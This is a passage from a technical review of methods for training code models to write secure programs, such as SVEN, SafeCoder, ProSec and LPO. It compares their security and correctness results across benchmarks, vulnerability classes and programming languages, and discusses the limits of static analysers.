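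A program counted as secure only if CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyser, Bearer, all passed it. On BigCodeBench, SVEN and SafeCoder generally lowered secure-pass@1. The published version of the study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, adds significance tests. The change with SVEN was significant at the 5% level for four of the five models and borderline for the fifth, StarCoder-1B. The change with SafeCoder was significant for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder, whose score barely changed.

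The study reports each change in standard deviations, and the largest for these two methods was 0.24. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail outcome is at most 50 percentage points, so the largest loss was at most about 12 points. These small models had low scores to begin with, so a loss of that size can still remove a large part of their usable output.

The results on the security-related tasks were less clear. Eight of the ten comparisons showed no significant change in secure-pass@1. But these tasks were so hard that even GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of them. When a model solves so few tasks, an experiment is unlikely to detect harm or benefit.

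The researchers also considered whether secure-pass@1 is too strict, since a program that fails one test in ten may need only a small correction. They proposed a score called SAFE, which gives partial credit:

SAFE = secure × (eᵠ − 1) / (e − 1)

Here "secure" is 1 if no analyser flags the program and 0 otherwise, and q is the share of test cases the program passes. A secure program that passes 90% of its tests scores 0.85, and one that passes half scores 0.38. On BigCodeBench, SVEN and SafeCoder still lowered this score for most models, so the trained models were failing more than an occasional edge case. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) keeps the strict joint measure as its main result, because a program must pass everything before anyone can deploy it, and reports SAFE beside it.

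Dai and colleagues then looked at individual tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had solved 146 BigCodeBench tasks with insecure code. With SVEN, 69 of those programs became secure but stopped working. The researchers read the 69 and found that about three quarters had lost the code that contained the flaw, and another 9% were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. SafeCoder broke 20 of the same 146 programs. Most of these had also lost the vulnerable code, but a quarter contained a flaw that all three analysers had missed.

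Training also broke programs that had been both correct and secure. On BigCodeBench, SVEN left between 34% and 72% of these programs secure but no longer correct, depending on the model, and SafeCoder between 21% and 84%. The analysers had found no flaws in these programs, so the damage did not come from fixing vulnerabilities. The percentages exaggerate the net harm, since any change to a model, even a harmless one, makes it fail some tasks it used to solve and solve others it used to fail. Secure-pass@1 is the fairer measure because it counts changes in both directions.

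These tests may have been less favorable to the two methods than their own studies were. He and Vechev had never tried SVEN on any of these five models, and they had needed different weights for its KL loss on different models, so a poorly chosen weight could account for some of the broken code. SafeCoder would best be compared with the same model after ordinary instruction tuning, but Peng and colleagues used the pretrained CodeLlama as their baseline on CWEval. Part of the loss they found could therefore come from the instruction tuning.

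Even so, the direction of the joint results is fairly consistent. SafeCoder lowered the joint score on CWEval and, for most models, on BigCodeBench. SVEN lowered it on BigCodeBench and in the task-vector study. CodeGuard+ is the exception, and it is also the test closest to SVEN's original conditions. It used one of He and Vechev's models with the prefix they had trained for it, and a third of its prompts came from the Copilot scenarios they had also used. Three points is therefore a rather generous estimate of what SVEN adds for someone who needs working code.

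### When the analyser is wrong

Joint scores still depend on the security check. CodeGuard+ and Dai and colleagues' study both used static analysers for this check, and these miss many flaws. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), the creators of SecurityEval checked programs written by Copilot both with CodeQL and by hand. CodeQL found the expected flaw in 18.46% of the programs, and the human reviewers found it in 73.84%. Even if every CodeQL warning was right, it caught only a quarter of the flaws the reviewers found. The detector in CyberSecEval, another security benchmark, did better, catching 79% of the flaws that reviewers had labelled.

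Analysers also disagree. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, Dai and colleagues got a security rate of 98.8% from CodeQL, 74.8% from Bandit and 65.4% from Bearer. To find out which was more accurate, they inspected by hand a sample of 44 programs that Mistral-7B had written with SVEN. The published counts cover 42, of which the reviewers considered 21 vulnerable and 21 secure. Two language models also judged the programs.

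| Judge | Flagged, of 21 vulnerable programs | Flagged, of 21 secure programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 flaws. The language models did raise false alarms, and Llama flagged every program it saw. This is a reason to be cautious about GPT-4o's judgments in the CodeSecEval audit. GPT-4o passed about as few programs as the unit tests did, but they may not have been the same ones, and a judge that flags nearly everything would also pass few.

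Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. One BigCodeBench task asks for a function that runs a given backup script and records when it started and finished. One model's code passes the script's name to the command interpreter. Because the function never checks the script for malicious commands, Dai and colleagues count this as a command injection that CodeQL missed. But the task was to run the script, so another reviewer might call the program correct. Some of the 19 missed flaws could be open to the same disagreement.

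These errors do not necessarily invalidate the security gains in the SVEN and SafeCoder studies. Suppose training reduces the number of vulnerable programs from 40 in 100 to 20, and the analyser detects half of them each time. The measured number falls from 20 to 10, so the study understates the improvement. But training may also change which flaws the model writes, and the analyser may miss more of the new ones. If 40 programs are vulnerable both before and after training, but the analyser detects 30 before and 20 after, the measured security rate rises from 70% to 80% with no real improvement. This risk is greater for SafeCoder than for SVEN, because CodeQL also helped to select SafeCoder's training data.

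CodeQL probably did better in the original experiments than in these checks, because each original scenario had one known flaw to look for. Dai and colleagues reproduced the CodeQL results on those scenarios, confirming that the method produces the published security rates. Their reproduction does not show how many flaws CodeQL missed, and neither original study reports a systematic manual check.

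Fu and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both combined analysers, which catches more flaws but also adds every tool's false alarms. In the hand-checked sample, Bearer alone would have rejected six of the 21 secure programs. A joint score based on several analysers can therefore be too low for some programs and too high for others.

Newer benchmarks increasingly run attacks against the finished program, which avoids many of these problems. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* gives each task a set of functional tests, a set of security tests, and two reference programs. One program passes only the functional tests and the other passes both sets, which shows that the security tests can distinguish a vulnerable solution from a safe one and that a program can pass both sets. The tests still detect only the attacks their creators included.

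Attack tests are also harder to build for C and C++, where a program must compile and run inside its original project. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) provides such tests for 105 tasks from 41 open-source projects and combines them with static analysis. The best general coding agent it tested wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. Static analysers remain common for smaller tasks. *RESCUE* (2025), which studies a method that looks up security advice before writing code, used CodeQL to score security on the 94 scenarios then in CodeGuard+. But it reported the security rate, pass@1 and secure-pass@1 together, so readers can see whether correctness fell as security improved.

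## Results by vulnerability class and programming language

SafeCoder raised StarCoder-1B's average security rate from 62.9% to 92.1%. Across the 60 scenarios, some rates rose from 0% to 100%, some did not change, and three fell by 30 points or more. SVEN's results also vary widely by vulnerability class. These rates do not measure whether the programs worked.

### Twelve scenarios from the SafeCoder test

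The table shows twelve of the scenario-level results that He and colleagues published for StarCoder-1B. "Pairs" is the number of fixes they collected for the scenario's vulnerability class and language, before they set aside a tenth of the data for validation. The last three columns give security rates in percent after ordinary instruction tuning, after adding only SVEN's pairs, and after also adding the collected pairs, which is the full SafeCoder method.

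| Task | Class | Language | Pairs | Tuning alone | With SVEN's pairs | Full SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse a remote XML file | CWE-611 | Java | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Make a secure web request | CWE-295 | Go | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Configure web security | CWE-352 | Java | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Return a requested file | CWE-022 | JavaScript | 6 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Read a requested file | CWE-022 | Ruby | 4 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
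| Extract a zip file | CWE-022 | Java | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Save a configuration file | CWE-732 | C | 1 | 32 | 30 | 81 |
| Generate a random password | CWE-338 | JavaScript | 2 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| Generate an RSA key pair | CWE-326 | Java | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generate an RSA private key | CWE-326 | Go | 3 | 54 | 81 | 24 |
| Hash a password | CWE-327 | Python | 23 | 97 | 93 | 3 |
| Select items in a database | CWE-089 | Go | 8 | 81 | 100 | 5 |

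The XML scenario shows that a few examples can be enough. An XML document can tell the program that reads it to load other files, which lets an attacker read private files on the server. Java programmers prevent this by changing a setting on the parser. After ordinary tuning, CodeQL flagged every program the model wrote for this scenario, and after SafeCoder it flagged none. The collected set had only two Java fixes for this class, but the researchers duplicated rare fixes and went through the data twice, so the model trained on Java XML fixes about 40 times.

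The number of pairs is a poor predictor of the result. The largest fall came in a class with 23 Python fixes, while the C configuration-file scenario improved by 49 points with a single pair, which may have ended up in the validation set. In Python, the rate of choosing a long enough RSA key rose from 83% to 100% with three pairs. That improvement did not carry over to Java, where the rate stayed at 0%, although it had been 38% before any instruction tuning.

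### Three reversals

The three large falls occurred only after He and colleagues added the collected pairs. With SVEN's pairs alone, the model's security rate was 93% for password hashing in Python, 100% for the database query in Go and 81% for RSA keys in Go. Adding the collected pairs reduced these rates to 3%, 5% and 24%, even though those pairs included fixes for the same vulnerability classes in the same languages.

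One possible cause is that the fixes suited a different task. Passwords need a slow hash function, so that an attacker who steals the hashes cannot test guesses quickly. A fast function such as SHA-256 is fine for checking whether a file has changed. If many of the 23 Python fixes replaced an older fast function with SHA-256, the model may have learned to use it for passwords too. The dataset is public, so someone could test this explanation by reading the fixes.

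The unlikelihood loss could also have contributed. It lowers the probability of an insecure token without controlling which other token becomes more likely. In a language with few examples, that other token could also be insecure.

A third possibility is chance in a single training run, because some scenarios changed just as much without any security data. Ordinary instruction tuning moved the Python password scenario from 30% to 97% and the JavaScript password scenario from 93% to 0%. In these scenarios, a small change in the model's probabilities seems to change nearly every program it writes. Training with several random seeds, with and without the Go database fixes, would show whether those fixes caused the fall in that scenario.

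### How little one scenario can prove

The 42 scenarios that He and colleagues added cover 36 combinations of vulnerability class and language, and 31 of those combinations have only one scenario. The model wrote 100 programs for each scenario, but after SafeCoder training, the share of secure programs was at least 95% or at most 5% in 51 of the 60 total scenarios, so most scenarios are close to a single success or failure.

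If training made the model secure on only 5% of the possible tasks for a combination of vulnerability class and language, a randomly chosen scenario would still show a success one time in 20. By the usual 5% standard, one success in one scenario is therefore compatible with any true share from 5% to 100%. Two successes in two scenarios rule out only shares below about 22%.

The two Python scenarios for weak cryptography gave very different results. The model matched a certificate against a known hash securely every time, with or without SafeCoder. In password hashing, its rate of secure code fell from 97% without SafeCoder to 3% with it.

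### Transfer between languages

SVEN's pairs cover only Python and C/C++, so the run that used them without the collected pairs shows whether fixes in those languages improved code in others. The table gives the security rates before and after adding SVEN's pairs to ordinary instruction tuning, for the four web-related classes in SVEN's data. A dash means the test had no such scenario.

| Class | JavaScript | Ruby | Java | Go |
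|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | – |
| Operating-system command injection | 0 → 5 | 0 → 96 | – | – |
| Cross-site scripting | 0 → 1 | 100 → 100 | 16 → 92 | 0 → 58 |
| SQL injection | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | – | 81 → 100 |

Nine of these scenarios had room to improve. Five of them improved by at least 19 points, and the other four by at most 5. No language consistently improved more than the others. JavaScript had the largest gain in path traversal but almost none in command injection or cross-site scripting.

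The pattern is hard to interpret because the tasks differ as well as the languages. For example, the JavaScript path traversal scenario returns a file, while the Java one extracts an archive. SVEN's pairs also changed results in classes they did not cover. The rate for Go RSA keys rose from 54% to 81%, and the rate for a JavaScript scenario about saving a user's to-do item fell from 87% to 55%. A change of 20 or 30 points is therefore weak evidence of transfer, although the jumps to 92%, 96% and 100% are much larger.

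Averaging the scenario rates by language shows where the collected pairs helped. When combined across languages, these plain averages are up to about one percentage point below the published overall rates.

| Language | Scenarios | Tuning alone | With SVEN's pairs | Full SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 16 | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| C/C++ | 16 | 71% | 83% | 95% |
| JavaScript | 10 | 50% | 60% | 92% |
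| Ruby | 7 | 57% | 71% | 100% |
| Go | 6 | 56% | 73% | 72% |
| Java | 5 | 3% | 18% | 80% |

The collected pairs made the largest difference in Java, JavaScript and Ruby. In Go, they raised two scenarios to 100% but sharply lowered two others, so the average hardly changed. A developer who works mainly in Go would benefit much less from the pairs than they might expect from the overall rate of 92.1%.

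### Classes absent from training

He et al. also tested SafeCoder on 15 Python scenarios from ten vulnerability classes that its training data did not cover. The security rate rose from 57.7% to 67.4% for Mistral-7B. It changed little for CodeLlama-7B (49.3% to 50.4%) and Phi-2 (63.3% to 62.8%), and fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B. Mistral's gain equals about one and a half scenarios changing from always insecure to always secure.

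SVEN did better on its own test, where it raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 53.4% to 77.1% on 12 scenarios from four vulnerability classes absent from its training data. On 17 further scenarios from 13 classes, the rate rose from 49.1% to 57.3%. The gains were concentrated in 11 of the 29 scenarios. In one scenario about file permissions, the rate fell by 19.9 points.

Some of these absent classes are similar to classes in the training data. For example, one improved scenario, in the buffer overflow class CWE-119, involves reading an item from a fixed array. SVEN's training data has no pairs labelled CWE-119, but it has 145 pairs for out-of-bounds reads, which the CWE catalogue lists as a type of CWE-119 error.

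Results also improved in all three scenarios on unsafe deserialisation. With the prefix, the model was more likely to load data using `yaml.safe_load`, a function that does not appear in the training pairs. He and Vechev think the model generalised from other functions whose names begin with `safe_`, such as `safe_join` for file paths. If so, transfer depends partly on how a library's functions are named.

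The credentials scenarios show a weakness of checking for only one class of vulnerability. Without the prefix, CodeGen often wrote a fixed password into a function that checks whether a user is a moderator, while the prefix made it more likely to read passwords from a file. In He and Vechev's example, the program compares the user's password directly with the text in that file, so anyone who obtained the file would have every password. CodeQL counted the program as secure because it checked only for hard-coded credentials.

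SVEN and SafeCoder's results on vulnerability classes absent from the training data conflict less than they seem to. Seven of SVEN's 11 clear improvements were in classes that SafeCoder's larger dataset later covered, so SafeCoder left those classes out of its own test of absent classes. The classes that remained, such as injection into log files, may have less in common with any of the fixes in the training data. Synthetic fixes are one way to cover such classes.

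*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* reports joint scores for security and correctness on 17 CodeGuard+ scenarios from SVEN's nine training classes and 12 from four other classes: input validation, buffer overflow, deserialisation and file permissions. The table shows secure-pass@1, in percent, for two families of newer open-weight models.

| Model | Nine classes: untuned | SVEN | SafeCoder | Four other classes: untuned | SVEN | SafeCoder |
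|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 36.7 | 59.0 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6 | 49.4 | 69.4 | 57.5 | 63.7 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1 | 75.5 | 79.3 | 51.3 | 64.7 | 63.3 |

SVEN raised the joint score on its training classes by 4 to 9 points in three of these four models. The score fell in the fourth, the DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters. SafeCoder raised the score in all four. These results are much more favourable than those of most other joint tests.

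On the four other classes, SVEN raised the average joint score by about 11 points. Most of that gain came from correctness. The average share of programs that worked rose by 10 points, while the average share of working programs that were secure rose by only 3 points, from 87% to 90%. SafeCoder's scores on these classes do not measure transfer, because its training data covers three of the four.

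The results on the nine training classes did not hold up well in a second study. In *DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmark and four models, SVEN changed the joint score by between −0.8 and +4.0 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 52.7% with SafeCoder, compared with 69.6% untuned. The task-vector study had reported 77.9% for the same model and method, 25 points higher. Both groups were comparing SafeCoder with a method of their own, so neither had much reason to tune it carefully. Differences in training settings can apparently change scores by more than most of the gains these studies report.

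### Flaws fixed by a safer call and flaws in memory handling

Some fixes replace a call with a safer one, while others require reasoning about a buffer's size or how long a piece of memory remains valid. He and Vechev's counts of secure and valid programs let us compare the two kinds of fix for CodeGen-2.7B. Each row of the table averages two scenarios.

| Class | Language of scenarios | Typical repair | Without SVEN | With SVEN |
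|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Python | use a placeholder | 81% | 100% |
| Command injection | Python | pass arguments as a list | 15% | 97% |
| Cross-site scripting | Python | escape the text | 20% | 99% |
| Path traversal | Python | call `safe_join` | 78% | 95% |
| Out-of-bounds read | C | check both ends of the range | 81% | 100% |
| Null pointer dereference | C | check that allocation succeeded | 15% | 70% |
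| Out-of-bounds write | C | limit what goes into a buffer | 67% | 89% |
| Integer overflow | C | check before adding | 79% | 90% |
| Use after free | C | stop using released memory | 96% | 90% |

In the eight Python scenarios, the prefix raised the average rate of secure code from 49% to 98%, cutting the insecure share by about 95%. In the ten C scenarios, it raised the rate from 67% to 88%, cutting the insecure share by about 63%. At a sampling temperature of 0.1, the model still produced insecure code in only two scenarios, both in C, one with a null pointer and one with an out-of-bounds write. Li and colleagues, who trained only on C and C++ fixes, gained about six points at best.

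Fixing command injection is a typical case of replacing one call with another. The original model often appended the user's directory name to a command such as `ls -l` and passed the whole string to the shell. With the prefix, it passed the program name and the directory as separate items in a list, so the shell never processed the user's text. The model can make this change without working out what the rest of the program does.

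Some memory flaws can be avoided without deep reasoning, however. In one out-of-bounds read scenario, the array has three items, and the original model often checked only that the index was below three, which lets negative numbers through. With SVEN's prefix, the model almost always checked both bounds. The array's size appears a few lines above, and the prompt includes a comment requesting a check. The check for a failed memory allocation is just as short, yet in one scenario the security rate rose only from 0% to 48%.

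Avoiding an out-of-bounds write requires knowledge from outside the function. For example, a safe buffer size for a decimal number printed as text depends on how long that text can be. SVEN raised the rate of secure code in this scenario from 34% to 79%. Use after free is the class that depends most on tracking memory through a program, but the test left little room for improvement. One scenario was already at 100%, and the other started at about 91% and fell to 80%.

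All the injection scenarios are in Python and all the memory scenarios are in C, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the flaw type from that of the language. The C training functions also average between 112 and 199 lines, and many of the longer ones probably exceeded SVEN's training limit of 1,024 tokens. A shortage of fixes is less likely to explain the difference, because cross-site scripting had only 50 pairs, while null pointers had 78.

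SafeCoder's results suggest that this kind of training can help with memory flaws. In the decimal-number scenario, StarCoder-1B's security rate was 0% after ordinary tuning, 5% with SVEN's pairs and 100% with the collected pairs, which included 13 more fixes for out-of-bounds writes. But the collected pairs also lowered the rate in an integer overflow scenario from 94% to 76%, despite including 11 new fixes for that class.

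### Training on secure answers in four languages

In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest gains from fine-tuning. They used ten scenarios, each an incomplete web program, in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. They used LoRA to train GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Each model wrote ten programs per scenario and language before training and ten afterwards.

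The training data consisted of secure programs that the researchers wrote by hand and checked with CodeQL, without paired vulnerable versions. The programs completed the same ten scenarios as the test, so a model could score well by reproducing its training answers. The study therefore cannot show how much a model would improve on new tasks.

The researchers' main measure was the total severity of all the flaws in a set of programs. CodeQL gives each vulnerability class a severity out of 10, based on public vulnerability records. If ten programs each contain a command injection (severity 9.8) before training, and an error message that reveals too much (severity 5.4) after it, the total falls from 98 to 54. That is a 45% improvement, although all ten programs still contain a flaw.

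The table shows averages across the four trained models. The "before" and "after" columns give the share of programs with at least one flaw. The "after" values come from applying each model's reported reduction to its original rate.

| Language | Before | After | Fall in flawed programs | Fall in severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 51% | 7% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| Python | 69% | 14% | 80.3% | 87.0% |
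| Java | 77% | 46% | 41.3% | 74.8% |
| JavaScript | 87% | 42% | 51.0% | 69.8% |

After the 74.8% improvement in Java, almost half of the programs still had a flaw. Training eliminated SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation in all four models, which fits the pattern that safer calls are easier to learn. Improper input validation (CWE-20) fell much less, by only a third in o4-mini. In about one in ten combinations of scenario and language, the trained model's programs contained a new class of flaw.

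Part of the difference between languages comes from what CodeQL looks for. CWE-20 made up more than 40% of the flaws in the original Java and JavaScript programs. In one Java example, CodeQL flagged `stmt.setString(1, email)` for it, a line that fills in the placeholder of a parameterised query. Parameterised queries are a defence against SQL injection, so a model that learned to use them perfectly could still produce code that CodeQL flags. For Go, the researchers had to write their own script to find flaws that CodeQL missed.

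CodeQL also flagged Python programs that hashed passwords with SHA-256. This supports one part of the first explanation for SafeCoder's password reversal, that a fix can be acceptable for one use of a hash but fail the check for another.

Even among models that have not been fine-tuned on vulnerability fixes, the language with the most flaws varies between studies. In the study by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, Java programs were more often flawed than Python ones. *The Language of Security* (2026) tested three open-weight models and found flaws in 37% to 41% of their Python programs, 6% to 10% of their Java programs and about 1% of their C programs. Pearce and colleagues found more flaws in Copilot's C than in its Python. The choice of tasks and analyser queries can evidently reverse the ranking.

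The trained models did little repair, although the title describes the work as fixing insecure code. The researchers prompted them with the same incomplete programs as before training. In repair, a model starts from a complete program that is known or suspected to be vulnerable, and it has to find and change the flaw without breaking anything else. A model writing new code has no existing flaw to find, so it has to choose a secure approach based on the request and the surrounding code.

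Fix pairs are also used differently in repair and in secure code generation. In repair, the vulnerable version is the input and the fixed version is the desired output. SVEN and SafeCoder instead use the fixed version as an example of what to write and the vulnerable version as an example of what to avoid. Success at one task therefore does not establish success at the other.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues see clear progress over Li and colleagues' much smaller gains, but the comparison is unfair to the earlier study. The new study used solutions to the test as training data, whereas the earlier one used data from real projects. The new study also measured only security, so some of the improvement could have come from programs that no longer did their task.

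### Correctness by language

Very few studies report how training on fixes affects correctness in each language. HumanEval and MBPP, the main correctness tests for SVEN and SafeCoder, contain only Python problems. SafeCoder's largest security gain was in Java, where neither test would detect a loss of correctness. Li and colleagues tested C++ and got mixed results. Peng and colleagues' joint test of SafeCoder covered five languages, but a large loss in one of them might not show in the overall score.

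With SVEN's secure prefix, the share of CodeGen-2.7B's C programs that failed to compile rose from 2.2% to 2.8%, while the share of its Python programs that failed to parse fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. These figures give no sign of serious damage to correctness in either language, but they are limited, indirect evidence because a program can compile or parse and still do the wrong thing.

Researchers have begun to report joint scores by language for other methods. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) tested FALCON, which gives a model inputs that break its program and asks for repairs. FALCON raised the joint score of every model in all five CWEval languages. On a second benchmark, SecCodeBench-V2, one model with FALCON scored from 30.8% to 100%, depending on the language.

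The same breakdown would be easy to produce for models trained on fixes, but it could detect only large losses because each language has few tasks. Al Mamun and Uddin report that CWEval has 31 tasks in C, 25 in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++ and 19 in Go. A single Go task therefore changes the Go score by more than five percentage points.

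## Synthetic fixes in place of collected ones

SafeCoder's search of 145 million commits yielded only 465 pairs, with very few for some vulnerability classes. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) argue in *PROSEC* that pairs are scarce because programmers avoid most insecure code before they commit anything, so the flaw and its repair never reach a public repository. Several groups have therefore used language models or repair scripts to write the training data. This is cheap. One group paid about $100 for 10,000 pairs, and another paid $224 for 15,600 secure programs.

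In their creators' tests, models trained on the synthetic datasets were more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's dataset. Results are less consistent in tests that also check whether the programs work.

### Training on a preferred and a rejected program

Preference optimisation trains a model on a request and two answers, one of them preferred. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a request for a Java web application that displays a user's text along with its first non-repeating character:

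```java
// rejected
out.write("In: " + strIn + "<br/>");

// preferred
strSafe = sanitize(strIn);
out.write("In: " + strSafe + "<br/>");
```

The rejected version has a cross-site scripting flaw, and the preferred one cleans the text first. Training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the two programs. Xu and colleagues used a variant called SimPO, with this loss:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log P(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log P(y⁻ | x) − γ )

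Here x is the request, y⁺ the preferred program, y⁻ the rejected one, and |y| a program's length in tokens. Dividing by the length gives the average log-probability per token. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred program should lead the rejected one. An older variant, DPO, compares each program's probability with its probability under the original model instead of dividing by length.

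Suppose the averages are −0.5 for the secure program and −0.4 for the insecure one. With β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, the loss is 1.07. If training moves the averages to −0.4 and −0.9, the loss falls to 0.58. The loss depends only on the gap between the averages, so it can also fall when the secure program becomes less probable, as long as the insecure program's average drops more.

This loss works poorly on fix pairs because the two programs are nearly identical. It weights every token equally in the average, so if five tokens out of 100 matter for security, the other 95 receive most of the adjustment.

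Some of that adjustment cancels out. As with SafeCoder's losses without masks, training pushes the probability of the tokens before the first change up for the preferred program and down for the rejected one. These pushes cancel completely only if the programs are equally long. If the preferred program has 110 tokens and the rejected one 100, each shared opening token gets an upward push proportional to β/110 and a downward push proportional to β/100. The net push is downward and a tenth as strong as the push on a changed token in the preferred program. Over 80 shared tokens, this equals the push on eight changed tokens, and its only effect is to make ordinary code less probable.

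### Pairs made from the model's own mistakes (ProSec)

ProSec's pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs come from the model that is about to be trained. Claude 3.5 Haiku lists the kinds of program in which a given flaw tends to arise, then rewrites ordinary coding requests to make the flaw likely without mentioning security. The model to be trained answers each request several times, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable programs. The model then tries to repair them using the analyser's warnings, and the pipeline keeps the repairs that the analyser no longer flags. The rewritten requests produced about 25 times as many vulnerable programs as the ordinary requests did.

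A model trained only on these pairs might call `sanitize` everywhere, even in a command-line program where it would garble the output. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs for ordinary requests, in which the plain program is preferred and the sanitised one is rejected.

These extra pairs were essential to keeping the model's code correct. When the researchers kept only a tenth of them, the share of vulnerable programs fell to 6%, the lowest in the comparison, but the correctness score fell from 43% before training to between 12% and 15%. With 70% of them and the researchers' selection method, 26% of programs were vulnerable and the correctness score was 45%.

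The finished dataset has about 10,000 pairs. The pipeline checks their syntax and length but never runs them, which means it can miss code that fails when run. One illustration in the paper presents `os.system(["ls", "-la", dir])` as the secure way to list a folder, but `os.system` accepts only a single command string, so the program would stop with an error.

Xu and colleagues took two models already trained as assistants and trained them further on ProSec's pairs and, for comparison, on SafeCoder's pairs with the same loss. They measured security on 694 CyberSecEval prompts, limited to the combinations of vulnerability class and programming language that SafeCoder also covers, and correctness on multilingual versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

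| Model and training data | Vulnerable programs | HumanEval pass@1 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, no security training | 50.6% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| with SafeCoder's pairs | 44.7% | 28.9% | 41.8% |
| with ProSec's pairs | 33.5% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, no security training | 52.0% | 24.9% | 34.5% |
| with SafeCoder's pairs | 40.3% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| with ProSec's pairs | 26.0% | 29.0% | 39.9% |

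The paper's headline figure of "25.2% to 35.4% more secure" is the relative reduction compared with SafeCoder's pairs, or 11 and 14 percentage points. SafeCoder's pairs helped too. They were applied as an extra stage on a finished assistant, a use that He and colleagues had left to future work.

### A preference loss on the changed tokens

Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, dealt with the dilution by adding token masks to SimPO. They call the result localized preference optimization, or LPO:

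LPO loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α · Σₜ (1 − mₜ⁺) · log P(yₜ⁺)

Δ = (β/|y⁺|) · Σₜ mₜ⁺ · log P(yₜ⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) · Σₜ mₜ⁻ · log P(yₜ⁻)

The masks m⁺ and m⁻ are 1 for tokens that appear in only one of the two programs, so the preference part of the loss ignores shared code. The last term in the first formula trains the model in the ordinary way on the rest of the secure program, with a weight α of 0.05, to preserve its ability to write normal code.

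The training data, called DiSCo, contains 9,987 Python examples in 431 vulnerability classes. For each one, GPT-4o received a description of a security issue and the name of a library, and wrote an insecure program, a secure version, an explanation and a short request. CodeQL or Bandit still found flaws in 37.4% of the secure versions. After GPT-4o revised them once using the tools' warnings, the share fell to 12.7%. Three revisions lowered it to 9.4%, but the programs became overcomplicated, and a model trained on them did slightly worse on both security and correctness.

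Synthetic pairs can differ in more than the fix. In the published example, the insecure function downloads a web page without checking the site's certificate. The secure version turns the check on, but also adds a time limit, an error message and a block that returns nothing if the download fails. The masks mark all of these as security tokens. The insecure version also passes a `context` argument that `requests.get` does not accept, so the function would crash. On average, the masks cover 26% of the tokens in DiSCo's secure programs, compared with about 9% in SafeCoder's collected pairs.

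The model first learned to write a security explanation followed by the secure program, and was then trained with LPO. The table shows the results for StarCoder2-7B on SecurityEval.

| Training | Programs with a flagged flaw | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| First stage only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| First stage, then SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| First stage, then LPO without the ordinary-code term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
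| First stage, then full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |

SimPO and the reduced form of LPO used the same β and γ. The masks therefore seem to account for most of the 24-point fall in flagged programs, and for an 11-point loss in correctness that the ordinary-code term then recovered. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because LPO needed a higher learning rate. Whole-program training with SimPO had no effect here, but ProSec used whole-program training successfully.

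Saqib and colleagues report that LPO improves correctness, but their baseline is the model before any DiSCo training. Compared with the first stage alone, LPO lowered all four models' scores on a set of basic Python problems by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Mistral-7B's HumanEval score fell from 37.1% to 28.7%.

The security tests also ended the prompt with a heading that led the models to write a security explanation before the code, while the correctness tests prompted them for code directly. The HumanEval scores therefore don't show how often the models write working programs when they are reasoning about security.

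### Programs written from the CWE catalogue (Secure-Instruct)

*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to build two synthetic datasets from the CWE catalogue's descriptions and examples for 44 weakness classes. The paper followed the 4,900-commit study and shares several of its authors.

For the first, the two models wrote 1,560 deliberately vulnerable programs. The analysers CodeQL and SonarQube both confirmed the intended flaw in only 475 of them. The language models then attempted five repairs of each. After the researchers removed near-copies of test programs, 856 verified pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs remained. The pairs cover 25 classes of vulnerability, barely more than the 23 in SafeCoder's collected set. Generating the programs meant that the set was no longer limited by how rare some flaws are in collected code, but it could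 still include only flaws that the analysers recognised.

The second dataset consists of 15,600 secure programs with no vulnerable counterparts. Both analysers passed every program, and the set covers all 44 classes and 78 combinations of class and language.

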